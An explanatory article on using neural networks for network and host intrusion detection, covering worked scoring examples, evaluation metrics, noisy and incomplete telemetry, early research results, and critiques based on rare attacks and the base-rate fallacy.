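# Neural networks for intrusion detection: why they are proposed and how they fail on noisy and incomplete data

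## How a neural network is used to detect intrusions

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or network for signs of attack and alerts its operators. Some systems use rules that experts write by hand. Others use a neural network, a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from example data. Researchers have proposed neural networks for intrusion detection since about 1990, arguing in part that they cope with distorted or missing records. Whether they do depends a good deal on the model's inputs and on how the system turns its output into an alarm.

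### What the system watches

The records the system receives, called telemetry, come in several forms. Packets are the small units in which computers exchange data. Each has a header, with addresses and other delivery details, and usually a payload, which holds the content. A monitor that reads payloads can detect an attack on a website from the odd characters in a single request, as Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues note in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (2022). But fast links carry too many packets to read in full, privacy rules often forbid reading payloads, and encryption hides their content. For these reasons, detectors have shifted towards flow records, according to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, a survey by El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026).

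A flow summarizes one conversation between two machines by its number of packets, number of bytes and duration. Traditionally, packets belong to the same flow if they share five header fields: the two addresses, the two port numbers (which identify the program at either end) and the protocol. Claise, Trammell and Aitken note in *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (2013), the internet standard for exporting flow records, that these five fields cover only one direction of traffic. Intrusion research commonly joins both directions into one record. Their definition also allows flows built from only a sample of the packets, so a valid flow record may be incomplete from the start.

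Other telemetry comes from inside the machine. System logs hold the messages that programs write as they run, and audit events record security-relevant actions such as logins and file changes.

Signature-based detection compares this activity with descriptions of known attacks. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, give the example of a signature that recognises a known piece of malware by the name of its email attachment, freepics.exe. An attacker can evade the signature by renaming the file freepics2.exe. Anomaly detection compares activity with a profile of what is normal and flags departures from it. In another of their examples, web traffic normally takes up 13% of the bandwidth at an organisation's internet border during working hours, and a much larger share triggers an alarm. An anomaly detector can catch attacks that nobody has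 described before, but it also tends to raise alarms over harmless activity that is new.

Both approaches can use neural networks. A network trained on examples of known attacks has much the same function as a list of signatures (many papers call this misuse detection), but it can also flag activity that only resembles an example.

### One flow, from packets to a score

In an invented example, an outside machine sends nine 60-byte packets to a company's server within two seconds, and the server answers once, also with 60 bytes. The monitor condenses the ten packets into four numbers, called features. A designer then scales the features to lie between 0 and 1, so that a quantity in the thousands does not outweigh one in single digits. In this example, the designer divides duration by 10 seconds, packet rate by 10 per second and packet size by 1,500 bytes.

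| Feature | Measured | Scaled | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 seconds | 0.20 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Mean packet size | 60 bytes | 0.04 | −3.0 | −0.12 |
| Share of packets from the outside machine | 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.80 |

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products, which gives 2.48 in this example. It then adds a constant called the bias, here −1.5, for a total z of 0.98. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any total to a value between 0 and 1, and it converts 0.98 to a score of 0.73.

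The operator sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alarm. This flow triggers an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, a trade-off that Scarfone and Mell observe many organisations accept.

A single neuron can only add up the evidence from each feature separately. A neural network arranges neurons in layers, with each layer's outputs feeding into the next, so the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another. For example, small packets might count as suspicious only when nearly all of them travel in one direction.

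Training sets the weights, usually by starting from random values and adjusting them on examples for which the right answer is known. Suppose an analyst has labelled the invented flow an attack. The target score is then 1, and the model's score of 0.73 is too low by 0.27. The usual rule, gradient descent, changes each weight by the product of the error, that weight's input and a small step size called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight on the outside machine's share of packets rises from 2.00 to 2.12. The weight on packet size hardly changes because its input was only 0.04. The bias also rises, and the same flow now scores 0.78. If the analyst had labelled the flow harmless, every weight would have moved in the opposite direction, and by more, because the error would have been 0.73.

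In a neural network with several layers, a procedure called back-propagation works backwards from the output to calculate how much each neuron contributed to the error. Training then adjusts the weights in the same way, and repeats the process over thousands or millions of examples. Any input that tends to occur with the label gains weight, whether it is a trait of the attack or an accident of the dataset.

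### Three designs and a rival

The most common design is a classifier, which learns from labelled examples of harmless and hostile activity. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) describe the usual procedure in *Kitsune*, in which an expert collects the examples, a powerful computer trains the model, and the operator copies the trained model to the device that monitors the traffic. The output can be a single score, as above, or one score for each type of attack. Rimmer and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the training data contain every type of attack the detector will meet. Most published classifiers also assess each flow separately, as El Mahdaouy and colleagues found, although the evidence of a slow attack may be spread across many flows and several days.

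An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer, which forces it to rely on regularities in the training data. It needs no examples of attacks. If it is trained on harmless traffic, it should reproduce harmless traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. If it turns the invented flow's inputs of 0.20, 0.50, 0.04 and 0.90 into 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, the reconstruction error, which is the square root of the mean squared difference, is 0.29. In the basic recipe that Mirsky and colleagues give, the alarm threshold is the largest error during training multiplied by a sensitivity factor of at least 1. With a largest error of 0.12 and a factor of 1.5, the threshold is 0.18, so the flow triggers an alarm. Their detector, Kitsune, splits the features among many small autoencoders and passes their errors to a final one.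 It learns from each training example once and then discards it, so it needs little enough memory to run on a cheap router.

Sequence models detect intrusions from the order of events. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) treats a system log somewhat like a text and trains a neural network on logs from normal operation to predict the next message from the last few. The model is a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that carries information forward from one step to the next. It gives every possible message a probability, and the detector raises an alarm if the actual message is not among the top few. In one of the paper's examples, a cloud system is deleting a virtual machine, and the model ranks a message that file deletion has begun as most likely. An error message arrives instead, and the detector flags it. Accepting only the top candidate does not always work, because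 normal operation often allows several next messages. For example, a program trying to reach another machine may log either that it is waiting or that it has connected. Accepting more candidates reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Newer sequence models often use transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. Transformers relate every item in a sequence to every other, so the computation they need grows with the square of the sequence's length.

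Detectors that use the same type of data can have different designs. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) compares five log detectors, of which two predict the next event, as DeepLog does, and three classify whole sequences as normal or abnormal.

Many experiments on flow records use a tree ensemble instead of a neural network. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which classifies events through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mean packet size is below 80 bytes. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the trees vote on how to classify an event. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of earlier trees.

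### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 flows, 50 of them attacks, and the operator compares its alarms with the truth.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless flows | 19 | 931 | 950 |

If a detector examines 1,000 flows, 50 of them attacks, and flags 40 of the attacks and 19 of the harmless flows, its performance can be measured in three ways. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that it flags, which is 40 of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless flows that it flags, which is 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, which is 40 of 59, or 68%. Precision falls as the base rate, the share of all flows that are attacks, falls, even if the detector does not change.

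F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Twice the product of 0.68 and 0.80, divided by their sum, gives 0.73. Some papers instead report a class-weighted F1, which averages the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless events in proportion to the size of each class. This can be very misleading. A detector that never raised an alarm would score about 0.93 on the 1,000 flows above, because it would be right about the 950 harmless ones. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) report the same effect in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*. When they tested tree ensembles on attack families excluded from the training data, the weighted F1 exceeded 0.998 while the detection rate fell to zero. The averaging causes this, not the type of model, so a neural network's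 weighted F1 can hide the same failure.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless flows score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. A detector with a good AUC can still miss most attacks. In a replay of 703,000 flows, the tree ensembles that Bouke and colleagues tested kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86, but most attack scores had fallen below the fixed threshold, so the models caught only 8% of attacks.

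### Noise, gaps and shift

Three different troubles with data often go under the name of "noise", and a detector that withstands one may fail on another.

Random noise is unintentional measurement error. Timing errors are common because the clocks on different devices rarely match exactly. If such an error increases the invented flow's recorded duration from 2 seconds to 2.3, the packet rate falls too, and the original weights give a score of 0.69 instead of 0.73. Deliberate changes meant to mislead the detector differ from random noise because an attacker can look for the change that lowers the score most.

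Incomplete data may be missing a value in a record, the end of a flow, some of the packets, or a whole log. Suppose an overloaded monitor drops five of the outside machine's nine packets from the middle of the flow. The packet rate halves, the outside machine's share falls to 0.8, and the score drops to 0.57, just above a threshold of 0.5. The record still looks complete. If the duration were blank, however, the neuron could not calculate its sum until someone chose a number to fill the gap. Bouke and colleagues fill such blanks with the feature's median in the training data, a common choice that treats the missing value as an ordinary one.

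Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it later processes. This shift can occur even when the records are accurate and complete. Scarfone and Mell describe a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job doesn't run during the training period, its next run looks like a serious departure from normal and sets off an alarm.

If a router begins to sample packets after training, its flow records become incomplete and no longer resemble the training data. Retraining on sampled records removes the mismatch but cannot recover the packets the router skipped.

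## The case for neural networks: learning from examples and tolerating imperfect data

Researchers first proposed neural networks for intrusion detection as an alternative to rules. Most detectors in the 1990s were expert systems, which compare a log of activity with rules that encode an expert's knowledge. *Artificial Neural Networks for Misuse Detection* (Cannady, 1998) argues that a small change in an attacker's sequence of actions can prevent a match with a rule. A looser rule catches more variants but describes the attack less precisely. If the administrator doesn't keep the rules up to date, users go on trusting a system that is steadily getting worse. Expert systems also tend to judge events one at a time, so they may miss an attacker who spreads the work over several weeks or shares it with accomplices.

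A large test in the same year gave some idea of how often rules fail, which Cannady didn't measure. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detectors on shared data. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that real traffic would have exposed private information, so they imitated the traffic between a small air force base and the internet. Software simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending email, browsing copies of real websites and editing documents. The team launched more than 300 attacks amid this activity. Six research groups received seven weeks of labelled data, then two weeks of unlabelled data in which to find the attacks. Three of the groups entered expert systems with hand-written signatures.

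At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63% to 93% of the attacks that had also appeared in the training data. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in the two hardest categories, attempts to disable a service and attempts by outsiders to gain access to a machine. In the kind of failure Cannady had in mind, most systems also missed a variant of an old attack, called warez, that differed from the training examples only in the size of the downloaded files.

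However, some new attacks were not hard to detect. Three systems caught about 90% or more of the probes, in which an attacker scans machines for weak points, and at least two of them were expert systems. The new scanning tools left much the same traces as the old ones. So rules could also generalise to a new attack if it resembled an old one in the features the rules measured.

### What proponents expected from learning

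As a remedy, Cannady proposed a neural network trained on examples of attacks and harmless traffic. Its most important advantage, in Cannady's view, was that it could learn the characteristics of known attacks and then recognise attacks that didn't match them exactly, so experts wouldn't have to anticipate each variant.

Proponents also claimed that neural networks tolerate imperfect data. Cannady wrote that a neural network could analyse traffic "even if the data is incomplete or distorted", which matters because random failures affect the information that a monitor receives. Similar claims became common in the field. Horeis's *Intrusion Detection with Neural Networks* (2003), for instance, describes neural networks as tolerant of imprecise data.

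The single-neuron example in the previous section shows why this is plausible. A clock error lowered the invented flow's packet rate from 5 per second to about 4.3, but lowered its score only from 0.73 to 0.69. A rule that flags flows of at least 5 packets per second would miss the distorted record, while a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag it. With a threshold of 0.7, however, the neuron would miss it too, and a rule with a limit of 4 packets per second would catch it. Tolerance therefore depends on how far the score is from the threshold and how much weight the damaged feature carries, and using a neural network does not guarantee that either will be favourable.

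Cannady also expected neural networks to be fast enough to allow a response before an attack did irreparable damage. This was reasonable because a trained network mostly multiplies and adds, but Cannady reported no detection times.

The last advantage was that a neural network gives a graded score, whereas a rule either matches or doesn't. Cannady treated this score as the probability of an attack, but a score of 0.73 is a probability only if about 73% of the events that receive it are attacks, and training doesn't ensure this. Even so, the score lets an operator choose how much to flag. Cannady suggested using a neural network as a filter that passes only suspicious events to an expert system. Operators usually had to keep an expert system's sensitivity low to limit false alarms, but they could raise it if the filter removed much of the harmless traffic. However, the expert system would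 miss any new attack the filter found until someone wrote a rule for it.

### Learning the habits of users

Some of the earliest neural network detectors modelled users' behaviour rather than attacks. *A Neural Network Component for an Intrusion Detection System* (Debar, Becker and Siboni, 1992) starts from the idea that users type much the same commands each time they do a familiar task, with less predictable stretches between tasks. A neural network that has learned these habits should be able to predict the next command, and a run of bad predictions may mean that someone else is using the account. DeepLog applied the same idea to system logs 25 years later.

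The simplest design would give the neural network a fixed number of recent commands. The survey *Research in Intrusion-Detection Systems* (Axelsson, 1998) reports that Debar and colleagues rejected this design because too few commands would leave out useful history, too many would bring in irrelevant history, and the best number changes as the user moves between tasks. They chose a recurrent neural network, which feeds part of its output back as input to the next step and so retains some memory of earlier commands.

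*Intrusion Detection with Neural Networks* (Ryan, Lin and Miikkulainen, 1997) reports a test of a neural network that predicted a user's next command. The data came from one anonymous user, who had issued 6,550 commands, 60 of them distinct. The network was trained on half of the sequence and then run on the whole. It predicted the next command correctly about 80% of the time, and the actual command was among its three most likely candidates 90% of the time.

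These are good predictions, but they are little evidence of how well the system detects intruders. Half of the test sequence was also training data, and all of it came from one legitimate user, so the test could not show how the system would respond to a stranger. A detector that flagged every command outside the top three would flag one in ten of the user's own. Debar and colleagues planned to use a separate expert system to discount harmless errors, such as confusing sh with csh, two programs that do much the same job. They also found that some versions of the neural network were unstable, for reasons they could not fully explain.

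Ryan and colleagues thought predicting the order of commands was wasted effort, because the order often doesn't matter. Their detector, NNID (Neural Network Intrusion Detector), used only how often each user ran each of 100 common commands in a day. It converted each count to one of 11 levels between 0 and 1, with finer steps for rarely used commands. From these values, the neural network had to identify the user, with one output for each user. The system raised an alarm if the highest output belonged to someone other than the account's owner, or if no output reached 0.5.

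The data came from a computer used by a research group of 10 people at the University of Texas. Twelve days of logs gave 89 user-days, where a user-day is one person's activity on one day. Ryan and colleagues trained the neural network on eight days and tested it on the other four, and repeated this with four different splits. On average it identified the right user 93% of the time, a false alarm rate of 7%. Every false alarm concerned the same person, who rarely used the computer and had only three days of data.

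On a computer with so few users, a 7% false alarm rate means about one false alarm every two days. With 1,000 people active each day, it would mean 70 a day, and Ryan and colleagues expected that the rate would be hard to keep low with more users to tell apart.

The paper's other main result is that NNID detected 96% of unusual activity. Ryan and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial days rather than on real intruders. They generated each day by drawing the level of each command at random from the levels recorded for that command across all users. NNID rejected 63% of these days as belonging to nobody and attributed the other 37% to one of the 10 users. They reasoned that an intruder has to use somebody's account, and that NNID would have only a one in ten chance of attributing the activity to that account. They therefore counted a tenth of the 37%, or 3.7%, as misses, which leaves about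 96%.

The reasoning is valid for random data, but the result depends heavily on the number of users. If NNID had still rejected 63% of the artificial days, the same calculation would have given a detection rate of 99.6% on a computer with 100 users and 81.5% on one with two. The artificial days were also unlike a real person's work, because each command's level was independent of the others. A real intruder who edits a program will probably compile it too, and may look much more like a legitimate user. Ryan and colleagues called the test only "suggestive" of the system's accuracy.

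### High scores on undamaged records

Cannady's own experiment applied a neural network to attacks on a computer network. RealSecure, a commercial monitor, collected about 10,000 events. About 3,000 of these were simulated attacks, most of them from scanning tools. Cannady described each event with nine numbers, which covered the protocol, the source and destination ports, the source and destination addresses, the type and code of any control message, the length of the data and the data itself.

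Of the 9,462 records left after preparation, Cannady set aside 1,000 at random for testing and trained a four-layer neural network on the rest. Training and testing took 26.13 hours in total. On the test records, the correlation between the network's output and the correct answer was 0.976, where 1 would be perfect. The network also identified the single attack in each of three short samples of otherwise normal events.

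Cannady reported a correlation but no detection rate or false alarm rate for the 1,000 records. The random split also made the test easier than it looks. A scanner produces many similar events, so the test records probably closely resembled some of the training records. The source address was also an input, so if most of the attacks came from a few machines, the neural network could have scored well by learning their addresses.

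The experiment didn't test the two advantages that matter most here. Cannady stated that it didn't address the detection of previously unseen attacks. Cannady also didn't blank out, distort or drop any inputs, so the score of 0.976 describes performance on intact records. The claim that the network would tolerate imperfect data was based on a general argument about neural networks.

The way Cannady encoded the data part of a packet makes tolerance even less likely. A database assigned each distinct payload a different whole number, which became an input to the neural network. The payloads in the two sample records that Cannady printed are numbered 3758 and 2633. These numbers don't reflect similarity between payloads. Two web requests that differ by one character could receive numbers thousands apart, while two unrelated payloads could receive consecutive numbers. A neuron processes its inputs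 as quantities, so it would treat the unrelated payloads as nearly identical and the similar ones as very different. If an error changed one character of a known payload, the altered version would need a new number, which would not reflect its resemblance to the original.

Cannady acknowledged that analysing payloads was the most difficult part of the problem and left it to further work.

### Generalisation depends on the encoding

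Ghosh and Schwartzbard (1999), in *A Study in Using Neural Networks for Anomaly and Misuse Detection*, monitored programs instead of users, reasoning that most intrusions involve making a program do something unusual. They took audit events from a Solaris computer in the DARPA evaluation and divided them into strings of six consecutive events. Cannady had numbered payloads, but Ghosh and Schwartzbard designed their inputs without numbering the strings, because the numbers would not have shown which strings were alike.

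The researchers devised a measure of the distance between two strings, based on which events the strings share and how far those events have moved. They described each string by its distances from several reference strings, called exemplars. Suppose a harmless string has distances of 1, 4 and 5 from three exemplars. If one of its events changes, the distances might become 2, 4 and 5, so the neural network receives almost the same input. If the strings were identified by serial numbers instead, the same change might turn string 17 into string 2,041.

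They built a separate detector for each program. They used randomly generated data as examples of abnormal behaviour, which led the neural network to treat everything as abnormal except the regions that normal behaviour occupied. The random starting weights affected the results a good deal, so they trained 90 neural networks for each program and kept the one that did best on a further two weeks of data.

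A single odd string is weak evidence of an attack, because normal programs also do unusual things sometimes. Ghosh and Schwartzbard therefore combined the scores with a "leaky bucket", a counter that adds each new score and loses a fixed amount at every step. Suppose the counter loses 0.7 per step and the alarm threshold is 1.2. Three scores of 0.9 in a row raise the counter to 0.9, 1.1 and then 1.3, which triggers an alarm. If there are two scores of zero between each 0.9 and the next, the counter empties in between and never rises above 0.9.

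The test set contained 22 sessions with an intrusion and 139 without. *Learning Program Behavior Profiles for Intrusion Detection* (Ghosh, Schwartzbard and Schatz, 1999) compared the same anomaly detector with two others. One was a lookup table of every string seen in normal operation, which treated any other string as abnormal. The other was an Elman network, a recurrent neural network that predicts the next string from the current one and its memory of earlier ones. The counts in this table follow from the percentages in the two papers.

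| Detector | Intrusions detected, of 22 | False alarms, of 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 15 (68.2%) | 2 (1.4%) |
| Neural network without memory, anomaly detection | 17 (77.3%) | 3 (2.2%) |
| Elman network, anomaly detection | 17 (77.3%) | 0 |
| Neural network without memory, misuse detection | 20 (90.9%) | 26 (18.7%) |

The neural network without memory detected two more intrusions than the lookup table and raised one more false alarm. Ghosh and colleagues described the two as similar. The Elman network did better, although they had tuned it the least. With only 22 intrusions, each one changes the detection rate by 4.5 percentage points, so the ranking is tentative. Still, it suggests that memory of earlier events helped more than the ability to recognise similar strings.

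For misuse detection, Ghosh and Schwartzbard trained the same type of neural network on attacks. It found 20 of the 22 intrusions but also flagged almost one in five harmless sessions. They blamed the false alarms partly on the labels. An intruder's session may include several programs, only one of which does anything wrong, but the whole session was labelled as an attack, so the network learned to treat some ordinary behaviour as hostile. They conceded that other misuse detectors found as many attacks with fewer false alarms.

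They also acknowledged that their detectors were far from practical use. Administrators would tolerate one or two false alarms a day, and to be useful the detectors needed false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times lower. On a computer with 1,000 harmless sessions a day, a rate of 2.2% produces 22 false alarms, so a tenfold reduction would be just about enough, but it would not be enough on a busier computer. Lippmann (1999) named a 100- to 1,000-fold reduction as the goal for the next generation of detectors generally, so the problem was not peculiar to neural networks.

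Ghosh and Schwartzbard's stated aim was the ability "to generalize from incomplete data". In their experiments, the data were incomplete because training could not include every normal string, so the neural network had to classify strings that were not in its training data. Success at this task is some evidence of generalisation, but because they did not delete events from the test records, it doesn't show that a detector can cope with a damaged log.

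One neural network greatly reduced false alarms. The DARPA evaluation included a simple baseline detector that counted 30 suspicious keywords, such as "passwd" and "permission denied", in each session. It found fewer than 30% of the attacks in which an ordinary user gains full control of a machine, even at 500 false alarms a day. In *Improving Intrusion Detection Performance Using Keyword Selection and Neural Networks*, Lippmann and Cunningham chose better keywords and trained a neural network to weight them. This cut false alarms roughly a hundredfold, to about one a day. According to Lippmann and colleagues, both the new keywords and the training were needed. It also helped that these attacks left similar traces in the training and test data.

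In the later paper *Multiple Self-Organizing Maps for Intrusion Detection*, Rhodes, Mahaffey and Cannady called translating traffic into numbers the greatest challenge of their research. They used self-organising maps, neural networks that arrange similar inputs near one another without needing labels, and proposed a separate map for each protocol. They pointed out that any choice of features makes some activity easier to see and hides other activity. A map designed with one type of attack in mind will probably be more flexible than a set of rules for that type, but they admitted that it might share the rules' weakness of missing attacks the designer never considered. They also saw no reason to use a neural network where a simple check works perfectly, as it does for some malformed packets.

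### What the proponents conceded

According to Cannady, a main disadvantage of neural networks is that they depend entirely on their training data. Misuse detection might require thousands of attack examples, which are sensitive and hard to obtain. Ghosh and Schwartzbard faced this shortage with the DARPA data, which contained between 100 and 1,000 times less intrusion data than normal data. After training their misuse detector, they had only 22 intrusive sessions left for testing.

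Cannady thought the more serious disadvantage was that a neural network is a "black box". An expert system can report which rule an event matched, but a neural network has only its weights, and even when it is accurate its designers often don't know why. This makes it hard for an operator to check an alarm, or for a researcher to tell whether the model has learned about attacks or about the dataset. For example, if Cannady's network had relied on the scanners' addresses, the correlation of 0.976 would not have revealed it.

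Learning also saves less maintenance work than the original argument implied. Cannady noted that most neural networks need retraining before they can respond differently to new events. Rhodes and colleagues expected a map trained on one site's traffic to raise more false alarms as that traffic changed, and suggested retraining it automatically at intervals. But the traffic used for retraining may contain an attack, which the map would learn to accept as normal.

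### The case today: evidence spread across many flows

The current argument for neural networks, which El Mahdaouy and colleagues survey, is less about variants of a single event and more about the relations between events. Many monitors now receive little besides flow records. A single record often reveals little, but a series of them can still show what is going on.

An infected computer may contact its controller every ten minutes, a pattern called beaconing. Each connection may look like an ordinary web visit, and only the regularity reveals the infection. A detector that scores each flow separately cannot use that regularity unless someone has designed a feature to measure it. A recurrent neural network or a transformer can learn it from the sequence of flows. Cannady made a similar complaint about rules in 1998, and the Elman network's result a year later was an early sign that memory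 might help.

Other designs use the relations between machines. A graph neural network represents each machine as a point and each flow as a line between two points. It repeatedly updates its description of each machine with information from neighbouring machines, so that information travels further with each round. This can expose an intruder who moves from one compromised machine to the next, even if each connection looks normal. Guerra and colleagues published one such detector, GraphIDS, in 2025. El Mahdaouy and colleagues report that it reached an F1 of up to 99.61%, averaged equally over the classes, and beat the methods it was compared with by 5 to 25 percentage points.

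GraphIDS also learns without labelled attacks, which addresses Cannady's worry about the supply of examples. During training, it hides part of its input and learns to fill in what is missing. El Mahdaouy and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of training made detectors less sensitive to wrong labels and to attacks hidden among the training data. This claim is more specific than Cannady's from 1998, and it concerns faults in the training data, not damage to the records a trained detector receives.

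El Mahdaouy and colleagues conclude that context can improve detection when an attack leaves a measurable pattern over time or between machines. The size and reliability of the improvement depend on the quality of the tests. They note that models trained on one popular dataset often do badly on another. They also note that a sequence model can look better than it is if its inputs include information from later flows, which a working detector would not yet have.

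A detector that uses context also depends on more data being correct. Some designs combine flow records with other sources, such as system logs or the requests computers make to look up website addresses. These sources have different clocks, and El Mahdaouy and colleagues warn that even a small misalignment can lead a model to focus on the wrong evidence. Sampling makes the volume of traffic manageable but may remove the events that would have revealed the pattern. A source may also be missing altogether, and the same researchers recommend testing detectors with sources missing.

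## The case against: attacks are rare, varied and easily confused with harmless activity

By 2010, researchers had spent two decades building learned detectors, but few organisations used them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had succeeded at recommending products and filtering spam but not at detecting intrusions. They answered that finding attacks is a different kind of task. They were writing mainly about anomaly detection, and they argued that it needed more care, not that it could never work.

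Machine learning has since become common in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and investigate alerts. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, surveyed 444 practitioners and found that 79% of centres use AI or machine learning tools, though only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The figures cover many kinds of tool, so they don't show how many centres rely on a learned detector.

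### Learning works best on what it has seen before

Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its examples than at finding things that don't belong. A spam filter learns from large numbers of both spam and legitimate messages, and only has to decide which a new message resembles. An anomaly detector typically has examples of normal activity alone. It works only if the closed-world assumption holds, meaning that those examples cover everything normal. Networks keep changing as people install new software or take on new work, so the examples never cover everything.

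If this is right, learning should be better at catching variants of known attacks than new kinds of attack. Catching variants was Cannady's main hope, but people usually choose anomaly detection to catch new kinds. Bouke and colleagues found a related problem with classifiers when they left some attack families out of training.

This objection applies mostly to learned detectors. A signature also misses attacks that nobody has described, but few people expect it to catch them, and it doesn't flag harmless activity just because that activity is new.

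Sommer and Paxson advised designers to narrow the task. Before choosing a method, a designer should decide which attacks to look for, in what environment, and how much harm a missed attack would do. The designer should also be able to explain why the method suits the problem. For example, a detector might check only what visitors type into the postcode box on one website. Harmless entries are short and look much alike, so a model can learn them easily. A database command typed into the box stands out, and the operator can tell what the alarm means. But this detector covers only one box, so an organisation would need many such detectors and people to maintain them. Ghosh and Schwartzbard took an early step in this direction by using a separate neural network for each program.

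### Unusual activity is often harmless

Normal activity is hard to define even on a stable network. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that basic properties, such as the amount of traffic, the length of connections and the mix of applications, vary enormously over seconds to hours. They suggested measuring over longer periods, because totals for a day or a week are steadier. But a daily total would hide a two-second scan like the invented flow in the first section. The problem affects any detector that compares activity with a profile of normal activity, including one whose limits an administrator sets by hand. It matters much less for a signature that looks for a particular malicious file.

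Even when the detector finds something truly unusual, the operator still needs to know what it means. Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the distance between "this is abnormal" and a report that the operator can act on. The autoencoder's alarm in the first section shows that the flow differs from the training data, but not whether the cause is an attack, a faulty program or a new printer. Sometimes the traffic doesn't contain the answer, because it depends on local policy. A bank might forbid a file-sharing program that a university allows.

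Handwritten rules also have a semantic gap. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alerts by cause. The alerts came from rules applied to the output of Zeek, a network monitor, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois from December 2020 to July 2022.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
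| Attack that failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger: the rule matched correctly, but the event had a legitimate explanation | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Security companies testing the centre's defences by arrangement set off 2.7 million of the benign triggers. Hosting websites for outside partners, which resembled a sign of a compromised machine, set off another 1.4 million. A better pattern recogniser would not have removed these alerts, since a friendly scan can look exactly like a hostile one. The centre needed a record of who had permission to do what, but Yang and colleagues found that its staff had not written down all the exceptions.

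The semantic gap therefore affects every kind of detector, but it is usually wider for anomaly detection, because a signature at least identifies the event it matched. A neural network trained on labelled attacks can also identify the type of attack, so the gap results more from learning only what is normal than from using a neural network.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Mistakes can also do a lot of harm. Sommer and Paxson compared intrusion detection with product recommendation, where a bad suggestion does little harm. With any intrusion detection method, each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can do serious damage.

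The number of false alarms depends heavily on how rare attacks are, as Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The argument uses Bayes' rule, which relates the chance that an attack causes an alarm to the chance that an alarm indicates an attack. Write I for "this record belongs to an intrusion" and A for "the detector raises an alarm". There are two ways to calculate the probability that both are true:

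P(A) × P(I given A) = P(I) × P(A given I)

Alarms come either from intrusions or from harmless records, so P(A) is the sum of the two. Dividing both sides by it gives:

P(I given A) = P(I) × P(A given I) / (P(I) × P(A given I) + P(not I) × P(A given not I))

The left side is the precision. On the right, P(I) is the base rate, P(A given I) is the detection rate and P(A given not I) is the false alarm rate.

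Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers produce 1,000,000 audit records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records, so 20 records are malicious and the base rate is 0.00002. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The precision is then 0.000019 / (0.000019 + 0.00099998), or about 2%. The same calculation in whole records, with two lower false alarm rates for comparison, is:

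| False alarm rate | Malicious records flagged | Harmless records flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | about 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 19 | about 100 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 19 | about 10 | 66% |

Raising the detection rate hardly improves precision. If the detector caught all 20 malicious records at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, its precision would still be 2%, but it would be 58% if the detector caught only 14 of them at a false alarm rate of 0.001%. At a 95% detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.0019%, or one harmless record in 53,000, for half of the flagged records to be malicious.

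This makes it risky to judge a detector by its precision in a test where attacks are common. Ghosh and Schwartzbard's neural network for anomaly detection had a precision of 85% in a test where about one in seven sessions were intrusive. With the same detection and false alarm rates, its precision would be about 7% if only two sessions in 1,000 were intrusive.

The required false alarm rate also depends on what the detector counts. Axelsson treated each group of 10 records as one event, which leaves 100,000 events a day. A false alarm rate of 0.001% then means one false alarm a day instead of 10, although the precision is the same. Published false alarm rates are hard to compare unless the papers use the same unit.

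The calculation doesn't depend on whether a detector learns, so it applies equally to rules. Axelsson also compared published results against a target of 70% detection at a false alarm rate of 0.001%. The anomaly detectors in the comparison had false alarm rates at least 10 times too high, while the best signature-based system in the DARPA evaluation came close to the target. But a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences that also learns from data, came close too. The comparison included no neural networks, which Axelsson regretted, so it doesn't show whether they do better or worse.

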